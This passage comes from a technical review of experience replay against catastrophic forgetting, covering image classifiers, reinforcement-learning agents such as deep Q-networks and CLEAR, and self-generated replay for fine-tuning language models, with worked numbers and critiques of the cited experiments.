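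They concluded that the new data act as a regulariser that stops the network from overfitting the ten stored images. This worked best when the rotation was small. At a large rotation, where an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, training on both gave 30%, worse than training on the buffer alone.

Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, proposed a different explanation based on the loss landscape, which treats the loss as a height above each setting of the weights. Training on the first task ends in a low-loss region, a connected set of weight settings that all do well on that task. They suggested that replay works because the network stays in this region while it learns the next task, but falls short because the network overfits the replay buffer there.

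In one experiment, a network was trained on one task, and training then continued on a new task from the same weights, once with replay and once without. The three resulting sets of weights define a plane, and the loss of each task was computed across it. With replay, the network first moved in large steps towards the solution for the new task alone. It then turned and moved in smaller steps along the edge of the region where the loss on the stored examples was low.

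Verwimp and colleagues also measured the first task's loss along the straight line between the weights before and after replay. If the two sets of weights lay in separate regions, the loss would rise and then fall along the line. Over 100 runs on Mini-ImageNet, it rose steadily, even after five tasks. There was also no rise and fall between networks trained with different random buffers, so the particular images in the buffer did not determine which region the network ended up in.

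The steady rise is also evidence of the damage. At the end of the line, the loss was zero on the stored images but much higher on test images from the same task. The buffer gives a good estimate of the old loss near the original weights, but replay moves the network to the edge of the low-loss region, where the estimate is poor and the test loss has already risen. Training longer on the same buffer and new data cannot fix this accuracy problem, because the network already classifies every stored image correctly.

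To move the network away from this edge, Verwimp and colleagues gave it a few extra updates on the buffer alone after each task.

| Benchmark | Images in buffer | Replay | With extra buffer updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 100 | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| Split MNIST | 1,000 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 25.7% | 29.8% |

The gains were largest with small buffers, as the explanation predicts. But the buffer holds equal numbers of images from each task, so the extra updates may help partly by correcting a bias towards the newest classes.

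These experiments support the old-gradient explanation. However, the gradient from a small buffer is good enough to keep the network in the right region but not to find the best point in it.

### Features last longer than correct answers

Accuracy also depends on the last layer of the network, called the head. The earlier layers turn an image into features, and the head turns these into a score for each class. To measure forgetting in the two parts separately, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, froze the features after each stage of training and trained a new linear classifier on them, using data from the old tasks. They call a drop in this classifier's accuracy deep forgetting and a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting.

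Small buffers prevented most deep forgetting across three image datasets and two kinds of network, but preventing shallow forgetting took far larger buffers. The difference between deep and shallow forgetting disappeared only when the buffer held nearly all the past data. The difference was much smaller when each task had its own output head, which helps explain why Chaudhry and colleagues needed so few images.

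Suppose, for example, that a single feature takes values spread evenly from 0 to 4 for images of an old class and from 5 to 9 for a new class. If the only stored images of the old class have values near 1, any threshold between 1 and 5 classifies all the training data correctly. But a threshold of 3 misclassifies a quarter of the old class, while 4.5 misclassifies no images from either class. The feature still separates the classes, but the buffer has no images that show where the old class ends.

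Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that long training makes this worse because of neural collapse, in which a network maps all its training images of a class to nearly the same point. The stored images then give the head almost no information about how spread out the class is.

Without replay, the features of old classes come to resemble those of classes the network has never seen. The average features of an old class survive only in directions that the current classes do not use. Weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks the weights, multiplies this surviving part by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, half of it is gone after about 13,900 steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that any amount of replay preserves the separation between classes in the long run, but the proof assumes that features change smoothly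 as the buffer grows.

Training the linear classifier requires labeled old data, so its accuracy measures how easily someone could recover the old task, not how well the network can still do it. Even so, the result shows that a few buffered examples supply enough of the old gradient to maintain the features, while a correct head needs information about the full distribution of the old data.

### A temporary loss at each task switch

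Most studies test a network only at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested it after every update. This revealed the stability gap, a drop in accuracy on old tasks after the network switches to a new one, from which it only partly recovered. On Split Mini-ImageNet with replay, average accuracy was 32.9% at the end of training, but the lowest accuracy on each old task after the network had learned it averaged 0.5%.

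The size of the gap depends on how different the tasks are. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three rotations of MNIST in turn. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

One proposed explanation for the gap is that the gradient on the old data is close to zero at the switch to the new task and grows only as the network forgets. With replay, the network therefore loses some old abilities and then regains them.

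In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained on all the data from every task so far to test whether a small buffer explains the drop in accuracy on old tasks when a new task begins. In one benchmark, each of five tasks contained different classes from the same 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely when a new task began. On rotated MNIST, the average lowest accuracy on old tasks was 86.7% with all the data, while the final average accuracy over all tasks was 97.5%. With a buffer of 100 images per class and rotation, the two figures were 83.1% and 91.9%.

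The two-weight network shows the same dip. Task A has only one example, so a buffer that contains it holds all of A's data. The network starts at the weights (1, 1) and trains on A and B in equal parts, with the same learning rate of 0.1 as before. Its output for A falls from the correct value of 2 to about 1.72 after 16 steps, then takes about 180 more steps to return to within 0.01 of 2. Yet every point on the line from (1, 1) to the final weights (0, 2) gives the correct output for A, because the two weights always add up to 2. Gradient descent leaves this line at the first step because A's error is zero there, so only B's gradient moves the weights.

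Hess and colleagues make the same argument for deep networks. Earlier work found low-loss paths between the solution for an old task and the joint solution, so a better route probably exists. They looked for one by applying the projection from GEM, the method that A-GEM simplifies, to the combined gradient of old and new data. On rotated MNIST with a buffer, this raised final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%, but on the grouped CIFAR-100 tasks it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%.

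The choice of optimiser affects the size of the gap. Momentum can overshoot at a switch, and in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, changing only the classification head's optimiser reduced the gap substantially. Hess and colleagues used momentum throughout, so it may account for part of their gap, but the two-weight network has a gap even without momentum. Their natural-image runs with a single pass over the data had no clear gap, so a switch does not always cause one.

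Test accuracy can drop even when the kind of data stays the same. *Chunking* (2023) describes such drops when a network moved from one part of a data set to another part from the same source. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar result under joint training. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven found the stability gap in agents with complete access to their past tasks.

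The gap appears even when all the old data is available, so missing information can't explain it. Random order can't explain it either, because under full replay every batch contains a fair sample from each task. Full replay also meets the update condition at every step. The remaining explanation is the path that gradient descent takes from the old weights. Tests at the end of a task can't detect the gap, but it matters if a system is in use while it learns.

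### When memory is plentiful

Storage is cheap compared with computation. Cho and colleagues report that renting a machine with eight GPUs costs over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs under $25 a month. They therefore ask what limits a learner that can keep a large share of its past data but cannot afford to retrain from scratch.

As the buffer grew, the network forgot less, but its average accuracy on each new task also fell, which indicates a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. A larger buffer leaves the new task with a smaller share of the training data. In the tenth task, the network has 5,000 new images. These make up 74% of its training data if it stores 20 images for each of the 90 old classes, but only 10% if it stores all the old images.

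Accuracy on new tasks is an imperfect measure of plasticity here. A network without a buffer soon assigns every image to one of the newest classes, so it rarely mistakes a new class for an old one. A network trained with replay has to choose among all the classes, which makes the new task harder even if it learns just as well.

The comparison with retraining from scratch is stronger evidence. Replay did slightly better with 20 to 200 stored images per class, but 2.7 points worse with 300 and 3.2 points worse with 400, so starting from the old weights had become a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues also found that when the network could use all the old data, its training loss was lower if they reset the weights before each task.

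They explain the loss of plasticity by saying that a large buffer makes successive training mixtures similar, so the old and new gradients point the same way and the updates become small. But the new classes can have a very different gradient from the old ones even when the mixtures are similar. A simpler explanation is that the old gradient is close to zero when the task switches, so the size of the first update is roughly the new gradient multiplied by the new task's share of the data. This would slow learning even if the two gradients were unrelated.

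Cho and colleagues propose Weight Space Consolidation, which moves less important weights part of the way back to their values before the task, then averages the weights over the rest of training. With 400 stored images per class, it scored 77.7%, two points above replay with similar training compute. With all the past data, averaging alone scored 77.9% and the partial reset alone scored 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for replay. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which they introduced for stability, rather than from the partial reset, which was meant to restore plasticity.

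These results suggest that a lack of past data is not always what limits the network. With more than about half of the past data, the network had enough old examples but learned from them less well than a fresh network would. Accuracy on old tasks would not reveal this, because a network can keep its old abilities while becoming worse at learning.

### A buffer that helps with new tasks

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, credit replay with helping networks keep learning new tasks. They studied the gradual loss of plasticity over thousands of tasks, in which a network learns each new task less well than a freshly initialised one would. One experiment used 7,000 versions of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently in each version. An ordinary network's accuracy on new tasks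 fell steadily. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, improved as it met more tasks when it also received a buffer of 100 examples. The Transformer had about 70,000 weights, less than 1% as many as the ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in a regression problem and in estimating future rewards. A recurrent network and an ordinary network that received the same buffer showed no clear signs of learning on either problem.

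This method gives the network the stored examples as input, together with the new example whose answer it must predict, whereas ordinary replay trains the network to predict the stored examples again. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Transformer learns a general procedure for working out a task from the examples in its input, known as in-context learning. If so, it could adapt to a new task when the buffer changes, with little change to its weights.

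The buffer holds only the 100 most recent examples. Each task in the regression problem lasts 10,000 examples, so the buffer contains nothing from the previous task after the first 1% of the new one. It can't preserve old tasks, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the network remembered them. They also did not test a Transformer without a buffer, so the benefit could come partly from the architecture. If their conjecture is right, it supports the idea that a buffer adds information to the learner's state, but that information is about the current task.

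### Old data that return only occasionally

Old data can also return without a buffer. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort and colleagues (2022) trained deep networks with ordinary gradient-based methods on long sequences of tasks in which old data occasionally reappeared. The networks forgot when the task changed, but their overall accuracy still rose over the sequence because they accumulated knowledge from one appearance of the data to the next.

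The linear model that alternated between two tasks without a replay buffer also improved from one visit to the next. Each time it returned to a task, it followed that task's gradient again for a while, and training on the other task then undid only part of the progress. Old examples can therefore help even when they do not appear in every batch or in shuffled order.

The length of the experiment also matters. Networks that improve over hundreds of recurring tasks would still show catastrophic forgetting in a test on two or three tasks that never return. Such a test would measure how much a network loses at one switch, but not how much it keeps after many. Ordinary training may be enough when old situations recur naturally in the data stream, and a replay buffer creates that recurrence artificially when they do not.

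## Replay in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent can forget even if it has only one task whose rules never change, because its own behavior partly determines which situations it sees again. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. It uses this experience to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Consecutive examples are nearly alike, as successive frames of a video game are. The data also shift as the agent improves. A beginner sees only the first level of a game, and a skilled player rarely sees the situations that a beginner's mistakes lead to.

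### How a deep Q-network learns

A deep Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. This total discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step into the future. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. It stores every step in its buffer as a transition: the situation S, the action A, the reward R and the next situation S′.

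Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, set out the training step. The agent draws a batch of transitions from the buffer and computes a target for each:

Y = R + γ maxₐ Q_θ*(S′, a)

The algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of (Y − Q_θ(S, A))², where Y is the target. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best estimate for the next situation is 10, the target is 10.9, and an estimate of 9 moves up towards it. The target network uses θ*, an older copy of the weights.

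Because the target includes the network's own estimate, training can amplify errors. A standard example has two situations and a single weight w. The network values the first situation at w and the second at 2w. The first leads to the second, the second ends the game, and there is no reward, so the correct w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, training on the first transition alone pulls w towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so any error grows. A target network slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because every refresh moves the target further from 0. Training on the second transition pulls w back towards 0. If the agent trains on both, w shrinks as long as fewer than about 80% of the examples come from the first transition.

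The mixture of transitions can therefore determine whether learning converges. Learning can fail to converge under a combination that researchers call the deadly triad: a model that generalises across situations, targets that include the model's own estimates, and off-policy training, which means training on data from a different policy. Replay is off-policy, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, because the stored actions came from a policy with older weights.

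### Decorrelation, reuse and preservation

A replay buffer has three effects on such an agent, and they are easy to confuse because the same random draws produce all of them.

Random sampling from the replay buffer decorrelates the transitions in a batch, especially when the buffer is large. Two transitions drawn at random from a buffer of a million steps are within 100 steps of each other only 0.02% of the time, compared with 19% for a buffer of 1,000 steps.

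The buffer also lets the agent reuse data. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the original settings, in which the buffer held the latest million transitions and the network made one update for every four actions. With the usual batch of 32, the agent trains on each transition about eight times before the buffer drops it.

Replay can also preserve old skills by bringing back situations that the agent no longer visits. But the standard buffer is first in, first out, so after a million steps of a new game, it holds nothing from the previous one.

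Replay's benefits can occur separately. An agent that plays many copies of a game at once gets decorrelated batches without storing past experience. If the copies cover every task, the agent also keeps practising all of them, and developers with large simulators often avoid forgetting this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, credits replay with reducing correlation, improving data reuse and smoothing the training distribution over recent experience. Preserving skills from earlier tasks is a separate benefit, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others.

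### Error bounds for correlated samples

Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, study decorrelation in a simple setting. An agent with a fixed policy learns a table of values, one for each situation, from a single long run. Its buffer holds the latest N transitions, and each update averages over L random draws. Their bound on the mean squared error has three main parts:

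- the starting error, which shrinks geometrically with the number of updates
- a sampling error proportional to 1/√L, because a batch is only a sample of the buffer
- a correlation error proportional to √(τ/N), because the buffer is only a sample of the world

The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. Sampling randomly from the buffer does not remove the correlation error. If the agent has spent its last N steps in one room, every batch is a well-mixed sample of that room. Quadrupling the buffer halves the correlation part of the bound. Since neither the policy nor the world changes, old data add no error, and a larger buffer always lowers the bound.

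Halgryn and colleagues extend the analysis to deep Q-networks. Earlier proofs treated replayed samples as independent, whereas theirs allows a dependence that fades exponentially with distance. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the average gap between the optimal values and those of the learned policy is

C · φ · √|A| / (1 − γ)² · n^(−s/(2s + 2d)) + 4γ^(K+1) R_max / (1 − γ)²

The first term is statistical error, which falls as the number of samples n in each round of fitting grows. The function the network must learn has smoothness s and effective dimension d, and |A| is the number of actions. φ measures how badly the training data match the situations the agent's successive policies would visit, and C is a constant.

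The second term is the error left after K rounds of fitting, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this term starts near 40,000 and takes about 1,050 rounds to fall below 1. The bound describes how the error scales, but it is far too loose to predict a score, since no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 100 in this case.

For independent samples, the exponent would be −s/(2s + d), so dependence has the same effect on the rate as doubling the dimension d. With s = 2 and d = 4, halving the statistical error takes 16 times as much data if the samples are independent and 64 times as much if they are not. These figures come from upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller. In the proof, dependence reduces the effective sample size to about n/log n, which alone would barely change the rate. Most of the slowdown arises because the bound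 for dependent samples includes the square of a measure of the network's complexity.

Halgryn and colleagues also measured dependence in three small environments, CartPole, FrozenLake and LunarLander. Replay reduced the dependence between samples but did not remove it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, dependence faded slowly along the agent's path and much faster within batches. These batches came from a sampler that draws contiguous blocks of transitions, which are easier to treat in the theory than the usual uniform draws with replacement. The theory also assumes that one fixed policy produced all the data, so it leaves out how the data change as the agent improves.

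### CLEAR and the preservation of old skills

In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether replay preserves what an agent has already learned. Their method, CLEAR, trains an agent on an equal mixture of new and replayed experience. The agent has a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward.

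CLEAR reweights each replayed action to correct for changes in the policy since the action was recorded. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the action gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A cap stops any weight from becoming very large.

CLEAR also adds a cloning loss on replayed experience, which penalises the agent for departing from its earlier behaviour. One part is the squared difference between the current and stored value estimates. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy μ to the current policy π:

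Σₐ μ(a) log( μ(a) / π(a) )

Suppose the old policy chose left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the current policy chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If it chooses left only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.8. The penalty is severe when the agent abandons an action it used to favour. Penalizing divergence from the old policy works like replaying old predictions in place of labels, as Khan and Swaroop did.

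In the main experiment, the agent practised three tasks in a repeating cycle in a simulated three-dimensional world. The scores below are average rewards over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the agent learned and how much it remembered.

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
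| One network, tasks in turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the cloning loss | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with replayed experience only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 50 million frames | 30.8 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 5 million frames | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

One network could learn all three tasks at once about as well as three separate networks could, so the tasks did not conflict. The drop in performance in the third row came from learning them in turn. CLEAR recovered most of that drop, and replay without the cloning loss achieved 79% to 93% of CLEAR's gain, depending on the task.

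Rolnick and colleagues found that small buffers worked well. In a run of 900 million frames, they compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames, filled by reservoir sampling. Only the agent with the smallest buffer, which held about one frame in 180, showed some extra forgetting. They suggest that it may have overfitted to its few stored examples, as image classifiers do.

Agents also needed new experience to learn late tasks well. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. CLEAR learned it equally well whenever it appeared. An agent trained only on replayed experience learned it worse the later it appeared, because the task then made up a smaller share of the buffer. Setting aside half of each batch for new experience keeps the new task's share of training from shrinking.

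On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than elastic weight consolidation. It also matched or slightly beat Progress & Compress, which protects the weights after each task and, unlike CLEAR, needs to know where tasks begin and end.

This evidence is limited because each result averages only three runs, and the three tasks kept returning, so the agent also relearned them from new experience. The design does separate preservation from decorrelation, though. The agents without replay still forgot, even though they learned from batches collected by many parallel copies of the agent, which already decorrelates the data.

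### How large and how old the buffer should be

Enlarging a buffer gives the agent more varied data, but the oldest data then come from an older policy. Fedus and colleagues separated these effects by varying capacity and age independently. Capacity is the number of stored transitions, and age is the number of updates since the agent collected the oldest one. The replay ratio, or number of updates per new transition, is age divided by capacity. The original settings give a ratio of 250,000/1,000,000 = 0.25.

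The experiments used Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, on 14 Atari games with three runs each. The table shows the median change in score compared with Rainbow's usual settings.

| Age of oldest data (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | 316,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −77% | −72% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −74% | −57% | −17% | +29% |
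| 250,000 | −70% | −57% | 0 | +13% | +18% |
| 25,000 | −32% | +12% | +17% | | |

Scores generally rose with capacity and with fresher data. But every agent made the same number of updates, so agents with a lower replay ratio collected more experience. The agent with a capacity of 10 million and an age of 250,000 played ten times as much as the standard one. The grid therefore can't show how much of the gain came from fresher data and how much from more data.

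A fairer comparison keeps the replay ratio at 0.25. The score then rises from −32% with 100,000 transitions to 0% with a million and +29% with 10 million, even though the oldest data become 100 times older. In this range, the benefit of more varied data outweighed the harm from older data.

Older data helped most in two games where rewards are rare, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. With a buffer of 10 million transitions, reducing the age of the oldest data from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates improved scores in most games but sharply lowered them in these two. Agents that drew only on recent policies seemed unable to find the reward. Reusing rare experiences was one of Lin's original reasons for replay.

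The benefit of a larger buffer also depended on the learning rule. Raising capacity from one million to 10 million transitions at a fixed replay ratio improved Rainbow by 29% but the original deep Q-network by only 0.1%. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to n-step returns, which add up several real rewards before using the network's estimate of later rewards. Adding n-step returns to the original network let it benefit from a larger buffer too. This is surprising because an old policy chose the actions between those rewards, and the method does not correct for that.

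Newer work, from 2026, has not settled on a best buffer size. Halgryn and colleagues show that the usual assumption of independent samples fails in practice. *Learning to Play* reports that larger networks made learning with replay less stable. Replay also does not fully preserve earlier learning, since Pusch and colleagues found a stability gap even with complete replay.

### Forgetting in CartPole

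Sanati and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing their argument for replay. They trained a deep Q-network on CartPole for 200,000 steps. Its standard buffer held 10,000 transitions, and the network made one update on 128 of them every ten steps, so it used each transition about 13 times on average. They repeatedly estimated the network's propensity to forget, which measures how far a learner's predictions shift on average when copies of it continue to train.

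Forgetting was high and unstable with a small buffer. It fell as the buffer grew, then rose to a moderate level when the buffer became very large. Task performance was also best at an intermediate size. Sanati and colleagues explain that the contents of a small buffer change too quickly to support earlier predictions, while a very large buffer replays outdated experience.

They found a similar pattern for the target network's update rate τ, which is unrelated to the mixing time above. Each refresh moves the target weights a fraction τ of the way towards the current weights. At τ = 1, the refresh copies the current weights completely. At τ = 0.1, ten refreshes would cover 65% of the distance to the current weights if those stayed fixed. Large values of τ made forgetting less stable. Very small values made it smooth, but the agent hardly learned. Intermediate values gave the best balance.

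Training frequency also worked best at an intermediate value. Forgetting became erratic when the agent updated after very few steps or after very many, and very rare updates also slowed learning. Changing the training frequency affects several things at once. Updating at every step instead of every tenth gives the network ten times as many updates in the same run and raises the average reuse of each transition from 13 to 128.

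The results show that replay settings affect the measure, but they don't isolate the cause, because a larger buffer decorrelates batches, covers more situations and holds older data at the same time. The agent had only one task with fixed rules, so the experiments did not test whether replay preserves an earlier skill.

The measure is harder to interpret here than in theory. The definition requires the copies to train on data from the learner's own predictions, which contain nothing new. A deep Q-network has no model of its environment, so each copy kept playing CartPole and received real rewards. Its predictions could therefore change through learning as well as forgetting. This may explain why measured forgetting rose and fell with the training loss, a pattern that Sanati and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agent uses forgetting to adapt.

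The measure also depends on the scale of the estimates. Sanati and colleagues convert Q-values into action probabilities with a softmax function, which uses only the differences between them. Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9 become 52% and 48%, while Q-values of 50 and 49 become 73% and 27%. A deep Q-network would choose the same action in both cases. As the estimates grow during training, the same proportional change can therefore register as more forgetting.

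The experiments are evidence against the update condition as an explanation. Each copy included the complete learner state, so the condition held at every buffer size, yet forgetting varied widely. If replay worked by reducing the learner's dependence on its history, larger buffers should have kept helping, but the largest did worse than intermediate ones.

A better-controlled test would fix the replay ratio and the number of updates and change one property of the batches at a time. For example, one agent could draw from a buffer while another received equally varied new transitions from many parallel games. Any difference between them would then come from the age of the data, not correlation.

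### When old data mislead

Stored transitions in CartPole remain accurate because the same push in the same state always has the same result. But the mix of states in the buffer becomes outdated, since it still includes states that a poor early policy reached. In other problems, the transitions themselves become inaccurate.

In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a T-shaped maze learned to predict four signals, one at each of four goals. Two signals were constant, one fluctuated around a fixed average, and one drifted over time. Replay made the ordinary learner's predictions worse because it kept training the learner on old values of the drifting signal.

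Their solution separates the rewards, which change, from running predictions of which situations the agent will visit. These predictions, called successor features, give less weight to visits in the distant future and depend on the maze and the policy but not on the rewards. A second set of weights estimates the current reward in each kind of situation, and multiplying the two gives the predicted total reward.

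Suppose a goal is ten steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The goal's successor feature is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. When the reward changes from 1 to 3, the agent has to update only the reward weight, and the prediction goes from 0.35 to 1.05. McLeod and colleagues used replay for the successor features and learned the reward weights from new data alone. Averaged over 30 runs, replay improved the predictions.

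This confirms Lin's 1993 warning that old experience can mislead an agent when its environment changes. The ideal learner here would forget old rewards but keep what it knows about the maze, so a method that reduced all forgetting equally would do worse.

Old data can also mislead an agent in a fixed environment, because its policy changes. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021) analyses agents that improve their policy by following an estimate of its gradient. Like CLEAR, these agents reweight old actions by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and old policies. This corrects for changes in which actions the agent chooses in a situation, but not in how often it reaches that situation. For example, the agent may rarely enter a room under its new policy that it visited constantly under the old one.

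Zheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting bias in the gradient. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates since the agent collected the data, because this sum limits how far the policy can have moved. It is smaller when the environment mixes quickly. If the learning rate falls as k^(−r) over updates k, the part of the bound due to data from update i is roughly proportional to

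(k − i) / i^r

With r = 0.5 and k = 10,000, this expression is about 1 for data 100 updates old, 10.5 for data 1,000 updates old, and 71 for data 5,000 updates old. The bound shrinks to zero only if the buffer grows more slowly than k^r. If the buffer grows at the rate k^r, the bound settles at a constant, although Zheng and colleagues state at one point that this rate is enough.

In return, replay reduces the noise in the gradient. If gradients from B different policies have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (B − 1)ρ)/B times that of one gradient. With ρ = 0.2, ten policies reduce the variance to 28% and 100 policies reduce it to 21%, but it cannot fall below 20%. Beyond a certain size, a larger buffer therefore barely reduces the noise further, while the bound on the bias continues to rise.

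This trade-off could explain why intermediate buffers did best in CartPole, although the theory covers a different kind of agent. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the bias, not its actual size. Old data do no harm if the policy has hardly changed, or if it returns to its earlier behaviour, as Fedus and colleagues point out for agents that cycle through a small set of policies.

### Agents without a buffer

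Early reinforcement-learning algorithms used each transition once and discarded it. McLeod and colleagues ran most of their experiments this way, with small models and a fixed representation of the maze. Deep networks usually become unstable when trained this way, which is one reason replay became standard.

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) showed that deep networks can learn from a stream without a replay buffer, batches or a target network. Its agents instead start with most weights at zero, normalise the network's inputs and internal activations, rescale rewards, and shorten any step that would overshoot its target. They also keep eligibility traces, which let each new piece of information update earlier predictions.

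An eligibility trace is a fading sum of past gradients:

z ← γλz + ∇Q

Each update moves the weights along z in proportion to the latest prediction error. The error therefore corrects earlier predictions as well as the latest one, which makes up for some of the lost reuse. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the value McLeod and colleagues used for λ, each step multiplies an old gradient's contribution to z by 0.891, so the contribution halves about every six steps.

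The streaming agents matched the sample efficiency of methods that use batches on several benchmarks, including simulated robots and Atari games. On a set of difficult tasks controlling a simulated dog, they achieved the best results at the time among agents that do not learn a model of their environment. They used the same settings throughout.

This is strong evidence that an agent can learn one task without decorrelated samples or a store of past experience. Nothing reduced the correlation between successive examples, and the agents stayed stable because their updates were better controlled. Decorrelation may therefore help deep Q-networks partly by compensating for a fragile update rule.

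These benchmarks do not test retention, because a separate agent learned each environment. The streaming method stores earlier tasks only in its weights. The trace fades about as fast as ordinary momentum, so it soon loses the old task's gradients. Well-controlled steps might slow forgetting, but they supply no gradient from the old task to oppose it. A direct test would train a streaming agent on CLEAR's three tasks in turn and measure its performance on each task just before that task returns.

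## Replay in language models

Like the streaming agents, a language model that trains on new text keeps what it learned earlier only in its weights, but it can produce its own replay data by generating text similar to what it trained on. Researchers can therefore test whether a learner's weights still contain what it needs to avoid forgetting.

### Stages of training and the missing old data

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability p. In this report, next-token training means training the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually came next.

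Pretraining applies this loss to a huge mixture of web pages, books and code. Pretraining the open model OLMo 2 used 4 trillion tokens and more than 90% of the computation, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). Developers then adapt the model. Continued pretraining uses the same loss on large amounts of text from a new domain or language. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples of a particular task, such as questions with good answers. Some developers add a short stage called midtraining, which uses a carefully chosen mixture of data. For OLMo 2, this stage used 50 billion tokens.

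Adapting a model on new data alone causes substantial forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text until its loss on such text fell from 1.49 to 0.97. Its loss on general text rose by 0.55, which means the probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.7. Its accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages fell by 12 percentage points.

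Joint training would prevent most of this but is rarely practical. The pretraining data for that Nemotron model was about 20 trillion tokens, some 4,000 times the size of the legal corpus. Many developers also publish a model's weights but not its training data, so people who adapt Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5 do not have the old text.

### Replay from the model itself

Robins's pseudopatterns of 1995 were an early form of self-generated replay. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) lists two later versions for language models. LAMOL (2019) generates artificial examples of earlier tasks, and Self-Synthesized Rehearsal (2024) shows the model a few examples, asks for more, refines the answers and keeps a varied selection. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use a simpler method. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, let it write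 freely, and train on this text alongside the new data:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the next-token loss on the new data, and λ sets the weight of replay. Marek and colleagues compare two choices for L_replay. One is the next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the frozen model π to the current model θ at each position in that text. CLEAR uses the same kind of penalty to keep an agent close to its old policy.

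If the frozen model wrote the text, the two choices have the same gradient on average. The divergence between the two models over whole texts x is

E[ log π(x) − log θ(x) ], with x drawn from π

Training changes only θ, so the first term is constant. The second term is the next-token loss on text that the frozen model generated. Training on this text therefore lowers the divergence, even though computing the loss doesn't require the frozen model's probabilities.

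Next-token training is noisier, however, because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer. Suppose a frozen model and an identical current model both give heads a probability of 2/3. The gradient of the divergence between them is zero. The next-token gradient is −1/3 after a sampled head and +2/3 after a sampled tail. These gradients cancel on average, but each step still moves the weights. Marek and colleagues attribute the difference in their results to this noise and to small batches.

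They first tested self-generated replay on a model with 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze the current model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The model retained all the earlier tasks when it replayed these samples, whereas its accuracy on them collapsed without replay.

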